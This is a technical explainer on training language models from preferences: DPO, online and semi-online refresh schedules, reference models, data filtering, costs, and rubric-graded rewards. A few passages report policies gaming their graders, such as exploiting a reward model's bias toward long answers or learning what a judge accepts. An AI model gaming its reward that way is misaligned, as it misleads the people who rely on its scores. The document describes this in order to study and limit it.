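He and colleagues compared six prompts for the judge, Llama 3.1 70B. The simplest prompt, which had the judge score one answer at a time without guidelines, produced the best policy, averaging 43.5 across several benchmarks. Showing the judge two answers at once gave 41.5, and the most elaborate prompt, with detailed guidelines and explanations, gave 40.3. Using one score without random sampling also beat averaging five randomly sampled scores by 1.9 points, and beat using a probability-weighted score like the one in direct-RLAIF by 1.4.

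This seems to contradict Self-Rewarding, which averages three gradings. The difference may come from the judge and the scale. Averaging breaks ties, and a strong judge using a ten-point scale produces fewer ties than a weaker one that gives most answers a 4 out of 5.

Scoring all the answers in one call is cheaper but less reliable. GPT-4o sometimes returned too few scores or mixed up the answers' numbers, so Tsai and colleagues had to discard those prompts. They also always put the teacher answer last, so any position bias in the judge affected that answer every time. Shuffling the order would avoid this.

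An open-weight model can also serve as the judge. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the Llama policy kept 62% of the gain it had made with GPT-4o, and with Mistral Large 2, the Mistral policy kept 82%. When the test opponent was an older GPT-4, the Llama policy kept only 45% of its gain, while the Mistral policy kept all of it. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher answers in these runs, so the results don't show whether an open-weight model can write those too.

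### How large a score gap to require

A close pair is more likely to have its answers in the wrong order, but a strict rule leaves fewer pairs. Tsai and colleagues tried minimum gaps from one to five points on their 0-to-6 scale:

| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average score, chosen / rejected | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 / 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 / 3.39 | 37.7% |
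| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 / 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 / 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 / 0.92 | 38.1% |

The win rates span only 2.4 points. The last row is surprising because 1,815 pairs come to at most about 57 updates a round at the study's batch size of 32, not counting reused pairs, yet that policy scored 6.4 points above the untrained model. A few dozen updates may be enough for much of the gain, or the sweep may be too noisy to rank the gaps.

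Runs of the same recipe can also score quite differently. The sweep used separate training scripts, and its run with a gap of two scored 37.7%, whereas the main run with that gap scored 45.3% and a repeat for the other ablations scored 43.9%. That difference of at least six points is as large as some of the effects that the study attributes to individual parts of the recipe. Win rates against the older GPT-4 also differed by 5 to 10 points between the two learning rates that Tsai and colleagues tried, so it makes sense to tune the learning rate before refining the pair rules.

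Other experiments agree that the closest pairs are the least useful, but disagree about very wide gaps:

- Rosset and colleagues trained once on all 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs and once on the 42,000 with a gap of at least one point out of ten. The smaller set did better, with a raw win rate of 11.6% against 9.6%.
- Xiao and colleagues' Llama model scored only 34.6% when the rejected answer was nearly as good as the chosen one.
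- He and colleagues got their best results with a gap of two or three points on a ten-mark scale. That beat a gap of one by 1.3 points and gaps of four or more by 5.4.
- In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which trained models that read images, the widest available gap scored 61.0, a random one 60.8 and the narrowest 60.0.

A minimum gap of about two points on a ten-mark scale fits most of this evidence. The LLM-jp-4 team used that rule and also required the chosen answer to score above 6. Results from He and colleagues also support a minimum score. When the score gaps were similar, pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8 out of 9 beat those whose chosen answer scored 6 or less by 9.4 points.

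### Teacher answers

Tsai and colleagues removed the teacher answers in one run and changed the rules for using them in two others. A further run left out the old pairs. All the scores below are against GPT-4o:

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
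| Teacher answer always chosen | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher answer wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No old pairs | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Dropping the teacher answers lowered the score by 6.9 points on the length-controlled measure but only 0.9 on the raw one. The length correction raised the score of the full recipe, which produced the longest answers, and lowered that of the run without teacher answers, which produced much shorter ones. Length corrections usually do the opposite. Tsai and colleagues say they have not validated the correction for such long answers, so the real benefit of the teacher answers could be much smaller than 6.9 points.

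The evidence is firmer for judging the teacher's answer alongside the others instead of always choosing it. Judging it gave better results, and Rosset and colleagues found the same in their original experiments. In the first round, the teacher, GPT-4o, gave its own answers an average score of 4.86 and the Llama policy's answers 3.28. By the third round, the policy's answers scored 0.26 points higher than the teacher's. As the policy catches up, a rule that always prefers the teacher would mislabel more and more pairs.

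He et al. found a more drastic failure. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained on a mixture of its own answers and other models' answers averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks. When the chosen answer always came from another model and the rejected one from the policy, the average fell to 15.9, slightly below its 16.9 before this training. Choosing only the policy's own answers and rejecting only other models' answers gave 23.4. In both cases the policy could learn to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of what made it better.

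*More is Less* (2025) reports a similar problem in safety training. Pairing GPT-4o's answers with the model's own worked badly, and a simple classifier could easily tell the two sets of answers apart. Safety was best when the classifier could separate chosen from rejected answers only moderately well.

A strong teacher may not be necessary. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model over those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The policy matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks, although the Tülu 3 team had used much larger models to write the answers and GPT-4o to score them. Neither small model was better than the policy, so the policy must have learned from the difference between their answers. Geng and colleagues found that the chosen answer only has to be roughly as good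 as what the policy already writes, and that above that level, the size of the quality difference between the chosen and rejected answers matters most.

When a strong model is available, its answers are worth including as candidates, provided the judge scores them like any others and both the chosen and rejected answers include some from the policy.

### Reusing old pairs

New answers reflect only the policy's current behaviour. If the policy has stopped making a mistake, no new pair will penalise it, and the policy may start making it again. Rosset and colleagues therefore added pairs from earlier rounds. These pairs keep their original scores, so reusing them takes training time but no further judging.

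Removing them lowered the length-controlled win rate by 8.9 points in the table above, but that run started from a different model than the others. Compared with a run that started from the same model, the length-controlled win rate fell by 9.9 points and the raw win rate by 3.5 points. The drop in the raw win rate makes this evidence somewhat stronger than the evidence for teacher answers. Tsai and colleagues did not check whether the old mistakes came back.

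The closest thing to a tested default is to mix up to 30% of the previous round's pairs into the new ones. RLHF Workflow probably trained only on each round's new pairs, and Self-Rewarding improved for several rounds with its own scheme, so a loop can also work without this mixing.

### What to throw away

Some answers, such as those that keep repeating the same phrase, should be removed before scoring. Prompts should be dropped if the judge's reply is incomplete or all the answers tie. The LLM-jp-4 team handled partial ties by picking one of the top answers at random and up to two of the bottom ones.

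Pairs that differ mainly in style are harder to spot, and DPO can greatly exaggerate the difference. Geng and colleagues showed this with bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B used about 6 per answer before training. After DPO training to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. Supervised fine-tuning of the original model on the three-heading answers alone lowered the number from about 6 to 4.4.

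A consistent difference in length could have the same effect, so the LLM-jp-4 team dropped pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This removes extreme cases, but a dataset in which every chosen answer is 20% longer would still pass. Comparing the average length of the chosen answers with that of the rejected ones would reveal this difference.

Labels that rest on an assumption also need checking. The CantoneseLLM team tried labelling answers by how they had produced them, assuming that answers written with an extra instruction to be verbose were better. For the 8-billion-parameter model, however, a judge preferred the plain answer on 54.2% of prompts and the verbose one on 19.9%. The team then ranked the candidates with a score that combined the judge's marks, the length of the answer and its reasoning, and the language of the reasoning.

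Requiring several judges to agree is the strictest filter. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a dataset on European financial regulation, began with 2,134 questions and two models' answers to each. Three judges agreed on the better answer for 858 questions, and at least one judge scored the answers 1.5 or more points apart for only 359 of those. Keeping 17% of the data may make sense in a specialised field where errors have serious consequences, but it also removes the questions on which judges are least likely to agree.

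### One pair, from scores to training

Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt, and a judge grades each three times on Self-Rewarding's five-point scale. The numbers are invented:

| Answer | Gradings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| C | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 |
| D | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 |

After the first grading alone, B and C would tie for best and A and D for worst. The means separate all four, so C becomes the chosen answer and D the rejected one. C ranks above B because of one extra point in one grading, so their order could easily have been reversed. The order of C and D is more reliable because their means differ by 1.67, a third of the scale and the same proportion as DNO's two points out of six. No other pair has so large a gap, so the prompt yields one pair.

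DPO now needs only the two answers and two probabilities for each, one from the policy and one from the reference model. The scores themselves play no further part. With β = 0.1 and the log-ratios from the earlier DPO example, the calculation is:

```
z      = β · ( log-ratio of C − log-ratio of D )
loss   = − log σ(z)
weight = 1 − σ(z)
```

| Stage | Log-ratio of C | Log-ratio of D | z | Predicted chance that C wins | Loss | Weight |
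|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Later | +4 | −6 | 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.27 |

The later log-ratio of +4 means the policy is about 55 times as likely as the reference model to write C word for word, and −6 means it is about 1/400 as likely to write D. Averaged over 300 tokens, each token of C is about 1.3% more likely and each token of D about 2% less likely.

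The weight is the probability that the policy gives to the wrong order, and each update moves the log-probabilities of C and D apart in proportion to β times this weight. As the weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27, the pair's effect on the update drops by almost half. A pair that the policy still ranks wrongly, with z at −1, would have a weight of 0.73. The weight never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing C and D apart, but by less and less.

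As the calculation shows, every pair starts with a weight of 0.50, whether the judge's scores differ by one point or five, so the score gap has to act as a filter. Tsai and colleagues note that in their own runs, a wider gap could change which pairs entered training but not their initial weight.

With the LLM-jp-4 team's β of 0.5, the same log-ratios would give a z of 5 and a weight below 0.01, so the pair would have almost no further effect. The weight would fall to 0.27 when the log-ratios differed by 2 instead of 10.

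The choice of reference model matters if the pair returns in the next round. RLHF Workflow keeps the original SFT model as the reference, so the pair's weight would still start at 0.27. DNO resets the reference to the latest policy, which returns both log-ratios to 0 and the weight to 0.50. Training then pushes C and D further apart almost as strongly as if the pair were new. Old pairs therefore reinforce earlier preferences more strongly in DNO, which may be one reason why removing them hurt so much.

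### What a run costs

Tsai and colleagues' three rounds took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours on a machine with four Nvidia A100 GPUs. GPT-4o wrote the teacher answers in about half the calls and scored the candidates in the rest. Grading each of the five policy answers separately three times, as in Self-Rewarding, would have taken about 960,000 scoring calls for the same prompts.

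In each round, sampling took three to four hours, scoring took about two hours with parallel calls, and training took six to eight. Sampling and training together used 108 to 144 GPU-hours over the three rounds. Training time depends on the number of pairs. In the gap experiment, raising the minimum gap from two points to three cut the number of pairs by more than half without lowering the win rate.

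## How often to refresh the data

Self-Rewarding, RLHF Workflow and DNO all collect new answers in a few large batches. Rosset and colleagues call this schedule batched on-policy training. It lies between offline and fully online training. The simplest way to compare schedules is to count the updates between refreshes, s for short:

| Schedule | Updates between refreshes (s) | Example |
|---|---|---|
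| Offline | No refresh | Basic DPO |
| A few large rounds | About 850 to 2,000 | DNO with Mistral 7B |
| A few large rounds | About 310 | RLHF Workflow |
| Semi-online | 5 to 100 | Semi-online DPO |
| Online | 1 | Online AI feedback |

The figures for the large rounds come from dividing each round's new pairs by the batch size, counting both epochs for RLHF Workflow. They are only roughly comparable because one update uses 128 pairs in RLHF Workflow and 32 in DNO.

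### A verdict at every update

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, took refreshing to its limit. Their method combines Lee and colleagues' judge with the DPO loss:

1. Take a batch of 128 prompts. The current policy writes two answers to each.
2. An LLM judge compares the two answers in both orders. The average of its scores decides which one is chosen and which rejected.
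3. The policy makes one DPO update on the 128 pairs, with the original SFT model as the reference.
4. The updated policy answers the next batch.

The policy wrote the answers, so the answers and verdicts depend on its parameters. Guo and colleagues ignore this dependence when computing the gradient, so each step is an ordinary DPO update. Direct-RLAIF also consults the judge throughout training, but the judge scores single answers and the method needs reinforcement learning.

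The policy was PaLM 2 XS and the judge PaLM 2 L, as in Lee and colleagues' main experiments. The offline policies trained on the public datasets with human labels. Guo and colleagues also tried two alternatives to the DPO loss: IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios, and SLiC, which stops pushing once the gap is wide enough. Human raters compared the results and scored each answer from 1 to 5:

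| Task and loss | Online wins | Tie | Offline wins | Quality, online / offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 / 3.46 |
| Helpful dialogue, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 / 3.44 |
| Harmless dialogue, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 / 3.57 |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 / 2.93 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 / 3.23 |

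In a four-way comparison of summaries, raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, with ties in the other 26%. The RLAIF policy was trained with the same judge as online DPO, so a better judge cannot explain the gap between them. Online DPO's summaries were much longer, but they also scored higher than the others at similar lengths.

Offline DPO also overfitted. Its win rate against the SFT model fell sharply after about 3,500 updates, while online DPO's kept rising and overtook it after 4,000. The human raters compared outputs from each method's best checkpoint, so overtraining doesn't explain why offline DPO lost those comparisons.

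Offline DPO learned from old answers labelled by people and online DPO from fresh answers labelled by a model, and the labeller seems to have mattered a great deal. Guo and colleagues varied the size of the judge that labelled the online pairs, then had Gemini Pro compare the resulting policies. On summaries, online DPO won 82% of its comparisons with offline DPO when PaLM 2 L was the judge, 47% with PaLM 2 S and 36% with PaLM 2 XS. Human raters scored the version with the smallest judge about the same as offline DPO, at 3.41 against 3.46, so fresh answers roughly made up for poor labels. A weak judge did better on helpful dialogue, where PaLM 2 S beat offline DPO 59% of the time with the smaller PaLM 2 XS as its judge, but PaLM 2 L raised that to 89%.

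When RLAIF's reward model replaced the LLM judge and the data was still refreshed at every update, the resulting policy beat RLAIF but won fewer than 30% of its comparisons with the policy trained with the LLM judge. This fits Lee and colleagues' concern about reward models becoming outdated.

A prompted judge is also easy to adjust. When Guo and colleagues asked it to favour short helpful answers, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90, and when they asked for very short ones, it fell to 40. Neither change required relabelling or a new reward model. Quality fell from 4.08 to 3.72 for the short answers and 3.26 for the very short ones, which was still slightly above the SFT model's 3.19.

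He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, kept the online judge but had it give scores, and used them to weight supervised fine-tuning. They report that scores agreed with human judgments more often than pairwise verdicts did, and that the method beat online AI feedback on MT-Bench.

### Refreshing every few updates

Fully online training has to wait for new answers before each update. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the benefit of fully online training remains when a slightly outdated copy of the policy generates the answers. They copied the latest weights to the machines that generate answers after every s updates.

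All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the maths task, a program checked each answer, and each pair consisted of a random correct answer and a random incorrect one. Prompts whose answers were all correct or all wrong produced no pair. The chat task used 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT users, and a public reward model chose the best and worst answers.

Offline DPO here trained on answers the starting model had written, with the same judge as the other runs. RLHF Workflow lacked this comparison. Lanchantin and colleagues also ran GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

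| Training | MATH | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4% |
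| Online GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3% |

On maths, refreshing the data every 100 updates did as well as refreshing it at every update. The online and semi-online runs differ by about the size of the standard errors, and all of them clearly beat offline training.

The chat results are less consistent. With s at 10, the policy came within 1.5 points of online DPO on AlpacaEval but fell 7 points short on Arena-Hard. With s at 5, it was 4.4 points behind on AlpacaEval and almost level on Arena-Hard. Training with s at 100 was too unstable to use. The chat dataset had so few prompts that 32 updates made a full pass through it, so the same s meant a longer delay relative to the dataset's size.

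The 8-billion-parameter model's 83% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo is probably due in part to the grader's preferences. Lanchantin and colleagues say that the policy exploited their reward model's bias toward long answers, and they chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward to limit this. The maths results are better evidence for fresh data because a program judged the answers. Refreshing the data added about 5 points on MATH, on top of the 6 points from offline DPO.

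Frequent refreshing had side effects. On maths, the policy's choice of next token became much more predictable in every online and semi-online run, so later batches probably contained less varied answers. Rewarding the policy for staying unpredictable did not reliably prevent this. DPO runs also sometimes diverged without warning. Raising epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser that damps updates when gradients are tiny, made this less common.

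### Why fresh answers help

Fresh answers help even when the judge is a fixed reward model, which adds no new information about human preferences. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several explanations for this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024).

In these experiments, an 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human raters. It relabelled four public datasets and later graded the finished policies. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, a preference model of the same size learned from those pairs and then judged the policy's new answers at every update. Both used the IPO loss. The experiments compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. Online training did better on all four datasets, with larger gains on summaries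 and helpfulness than on the others. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the offline runs' worse results, because they were tried with several learning rates and penalty strengths and the online runs with only one.

One explanation for online training's advantage is that the online policy sees a wider variety of answers. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair from an online run and using them for offline training. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. In random order, the pairs did little better than the ordinary offline data, except on the Chatbot Arena dataset, where they came close to the online result. The same pairs were therefore less useful out of order. Shuffling did no harm up to a certain level, after which results dropped sharply. That fits the finding that maths training tolerates a delay of 100 updates.

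Better answers did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues took both answers in each pair from a finished online policy, which wrote much better answers than the SFT model, and had the simulated human label them. A policy trained offline on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model. Pairs helped more when at least one answer came from the SFT model, the offline policy's starting point. A wide difference in quality between the two answers did not make up for the lack of an SFT answer.

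Offline policies learned to rank 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies ranked at most 50% correctly but wrote better answers. The probability of the dataset's chosen answers fell in all the runs, most of all in the offline ones. Lambert says this probability tends to fall in DPO. On-policy sampling limits the drop because the policy trains on answers it is currently likely to give.

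When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on only the better answer in each pair, the timing of the data mattered less, and shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. A plausible reason is that a good answer is still worth copying later, whereas penalising a bad answer helps only while the policy might give it.

The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. Those experiments used older models and a simulated judge, but Lanchantin and colleagues found that the gap persists in a newer 8-billion-parameter model.

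Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that some of iterative DPO's advantage over offline DPO comes from the reward model. Offline DPO has to learn preferences and writing with the same network, while iterative DPO first learns the preferences in a separate model. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same 2.8-billion-parameter starting point on the same pairs. The reward model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than the policy did, and it was better at picking out the best and worst of up to 16 answers.

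Their explanation is that the reward model has much less freedom to fit noise. Its final layer turns the network's features into one number, while the policy's final layer has a set of weights for every token in the vocabulary. The policy's implied reward is also a sum of log-ratios, one for each token of the answer. When Zhang and colleagues flipped preference labels at random, the DPO policy could memorise all the labels, but the reward model did no better than guessing. This supports Dong and colleagues' conjecture that a reward model generalises better than a policy.

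Label quality can't be the whole explanation, though. In Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment, a separate preference model had already labelled all the pairs, and offline training on them still lagged behind online training on most datasets, so the timing of the data seems to matter too.

### Keeping or resetting the reference model

The reference model, which the policy is trained to stay close to, can be kept or replaced at each refresh. Guo et al. and Dong et al. keep the original SFT model as the reference, while DNO resets the reference every round.

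The tilted policy from the DPO derivation shows what difference this makes. Suppose the judge's scores never change and every round reaches its exact optimum. Then, starting from the SFT model q:

```
fixed reference, any number of rounds:   p(y) = q(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z
reset each round, after T rounds:        p(y) = q(y) · exp( T · r(y)/β ) / Z
```

Further rounds help the policy approach the same target if the reference model stays fixed. If the reference is reset to the latest policy each round, the effect of the reward compounds, and three rounds at β = 0.1 have the same target as a single round at β = 0.033. For two answers that the SFT model is equally likely to give, with rewards 0.2 apart, a fixed reference makes the better one about 7 times as likely as the other, while three resets make it about 400 times as likely. DNO's reward changes between rounds, but its effects still accumulate.

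A fixed reference protects against cumulative drift. This matters most when the judge is a frozen reward model, whose scores become less reliable as the policy drifts. But a fixed reference also leaves later rounds less room to improve the policy.

Resetting protects against a large jump within any one round, since the penalty keeps the policy close to the model that wrote that round's answers. It also has a theoretical guarantee. DNO's exact update chooses the policy with the best win rate against the current one, minus the KL penalty. Leaving the policy unchanged would score exactly one half with no penalty, so the best choice must do at least as well:

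```
P(new policy beats old)  ≥  1/2  +  η · KL(new ‖ old)
```

Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement. The judge's preferences determine whether each policy improves on the previous one, so the policy could still move steadily towards the judge's mistakes. Like DNO's other guarantees, this one covers only the exact method, and Tsai and colleagues add that even there it does not imply that benchmark scores rise in every round.

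The most direct evidence comes from Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs. When the reference stayed fixed, online DPO's answers became very short and the validation reward fell, and faster training made this more likely. They suspect this happened because the model's answers were mostly either very short or very long. They also cite earlier experiments on tasks without checkable answers, where semi-online DPO could beat online DPO if the reference changed more often. By contrast, Guo and colleagues' policy kept improving for about 12,000 updates with a fixed reference. None of these papers compared fixing the reference with resetting it over several large rounds of chat training. A fixed reference looks safer with a learned judge, while resetting looks better when a program checks the answers, because a program gives the policy less to exploit.

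### What refreshing costs

Refreshing more often does not necessarily mean generating more answers. If the policy trains on each pair once, refreshing after every update (s = 1) takes the same number of answers and verdicts as refreshing after every 100 (s = 100). A larger s makes scheduling easier, because the machines can generate answers for the next s updates in parallel without waiting for new weights. Large rounds can also need fewer answers if the policy trains on each pair more than once, as in RLHF Workflow.

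The number of verdicts can still be large. Guo and colleagues saw a visible change in behaviour after about 2,000 updates, which took 256,000 pairs, or 512,000 judge calls with each pair judged in both orders. At the 0.4 cents per pair estimated earlier for GPT-5.4, the prompt tokens would cost about $1,000 for those updates and about $6,000 for a full run of 12,000. DNO's three rounds needed only about 64,000 scoring calls, although each call covered six answers.

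In DNO, sampling and scoring new answers nearly doubled the time each round took. Tsai and colleagues' offline DPO baseline, which trained on UltraFeedback's existing answers, scored 37.0% against GPT-4o, while DNO scored 39.0% after one round and 45.3% after three. Against an older GPT-4, offline DPO scored 66.4%, above DNO's first two rounds (61.4% and 64.9%) but below its third (70.2%). The team did not check whether training for longer on the first round's pairs would have done as well. Their online DPO run scored 29.9%, below the untrained model's 31.7%, but they tuned only its learning rate and draw no conclusion about the method.

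Refreshing only part of the data is one way to reduce computation. *OPTune* (2024) generates new answers only for prompts whose existing answers earned low rewards, and reuses the other existing answers.

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid new answers altogether. Their method, DP3O, trains a reward model on the offline pairs, then uses its probabilities to soften the labels for DPO. The loss is the soft-label one from RLAIF, applied to z, the policy's own implied reward gap. If P is the reward model's probability that the chosen answer is better, the label t is

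```
t = α + (1 − α) · P
```

With α = 1, this is ordinary DPO. With α = 0.5, a pair that is nearly even under the reward model (P = 0.6) gets a label of 0.8, and training stops pushing the answers apart when z reaches about 1.4. A pair with P = 0.95 gets a label of 0.975, and training continues until z is about 3.7.

They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a simulated human, using the same total number of prompts for each method. The table gives the average of two win rates, one against the SFT model and one against the dataset's chosen answers. In the last two columns, they had flipped some of the preference labels:

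| Method | Hours | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 0.92 | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 1.55 | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 2.67 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

Zhang and colleagues call DP3O's results comparable to iterative DPO's. With clean labels, DP3O closed half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO for about a third of the extra time, so it was efficient but did not match iterative DPO. Iterative DPO needed all three rounds to get ahead, scoring 41.2% after the first and 61.8% after the second. In larger tests on UltraFeedback, DP3O beat offline DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval by only 2.5 points for Mistral 7B and 1.1 points for Llama 3 8B.

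The noisy labels reversed the ranking. With 30% of labels flipped, DP3O won slightly more than half of its comparisons with iterative DPO. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO won only 17% of its comparisons with its starting SFT model, and its average score fell with every round. The reward model had learned almost nothing useful, so each refresh trained the policy on a new set of wrong judgments of its own answers.

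## Grading against rubrics inside reinforcement learning

Online DPO and direct-RLAIF both consult a judge throughout training. Since 2025, many teams have kept the judge in the training loop but given it the more specific task of checking each sampled answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The result is the reward in a reinforcement learning step. This makes preference pairs optional, though some teams still use them.

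*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats rubrics and constitutions as the same kind of object at different levels of detail. A constitution, like the one in Constitutional AI, applies the same principles to every prompt, while a prompt-specific rubric lists what a good answer to one question should contain.

### One grading step

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out a simple version. Their team at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, had OpenAI models write the rubrics before training began. For each prompt, the model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria that a judge could check one at a time. It also marked each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the team gave these categories weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A pitfall criterion describes a mistake, and an answer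 earns the weight by avoiding it. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

```
reward = (sum of weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights)
```

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. A user asks whether their father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can have ibuprofen for a headache. The policy samples four answers, and the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet:

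| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen because of bleeding | 1.0 | met | met | unmet | met |
| Suggests paracetamol, within dose limits | 0.7 | met | met | unmet | unmet |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 0.7 | met | unmet | met | unmet |
| Explains how ibuprofen affects bleeding | 0.3 | unmet | met | unmet | met |
| Pitfall: avoids telling him to stop warfarin | 0.9 | met | met | met | unmet |
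| Weight earned, out of 3.6 | | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Reward | | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Reward minus the average of 0.63 | | +0.28 | +0.17 | −0.19 | −0.27 |

Gunjal and colleagues train with GRPO, which makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely, in proportion to the last row. With rubric rewards, all four answers contribute, whereas best-against-worst pairing would have used only A and D. The size of the gap also matters from the start, unlike in DPO.

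The gap matters only within a group, however. GRPO usually also divides the differences by the group's standard deviation, which is about 0.23 here. If four answers differed only on the optional criterion, this division would scale up that small difference and produce an update about as large as this one. A judge's error on a minor point can therefore have a large effect once the policy's answers become similar.

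The example also shows a weakness of adding up weights. Answer C gets 0.44 even though it makes the dangerous claim that ibuprofen is fine. An answer that made the same error but met every other criterion would get 0.72. A blank answer would get 0.25 because it does not tell the man to stop taking warfarin.

If the task has a single correct answer, a gate can prevent this. In *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026), which covers fields such as law and medicine, the policy receives credit for its reasoning only when its final answer is right. *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026), on medical reasoning, adds a bonus for a highly rated explanation when the answer is correct and a penalty for one when the answer is wrong, to discourage fluent arguments for wrong conclusions.

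Criteria can also be scored on a scale instead of pass or fail. The judge in *ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews, scores each requirement from 1 to 5 before the weights are applied. Another option is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better than their weighted sum, whose fixed weights were easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune.

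### What rubric rewards gained

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 prompts each for medicine and science. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged them. The main baseline was close to direct-RLAIF, since the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Rubrics raised the score by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. Both figures are relative to the baseline's score.

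GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain there may come from the policy learning what that judge accepts. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more convincing, because the policy had to choose the right option.

A second experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The team trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

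| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric and a reference answer each added about 8 points, and together they added 12. The weakest rubric method beat the reference answer by only 0.3 points, which does not support Gunjal and colleagues' claim that it was clearly better. Model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' rubrics, provided the model had a good answer to work from. Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers scored only 20.4%.

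Generic rubrics were much less useful than prompt-specific ones. The policy did worse when Gunjal and colleagues applied one fixed list to every prompt, with items such as being concise and containing correct information, because such a list misses what a particular question requires.

Later work has focused on how to write the rubrics. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, compared rubrics from GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and a large Qwen 3.5 model with a human-revised version. The scores followed similar patterns, but the human-revised version was generally stricter, so unrevised model rubrics may let weak answers pass. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model trained on human preferences to write rubrics produced better training rewards than GPT-5's rubrics or a general human-written set. Preference data can therefore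 help train the rubric writer even if the policy is never trained on preference pairs.

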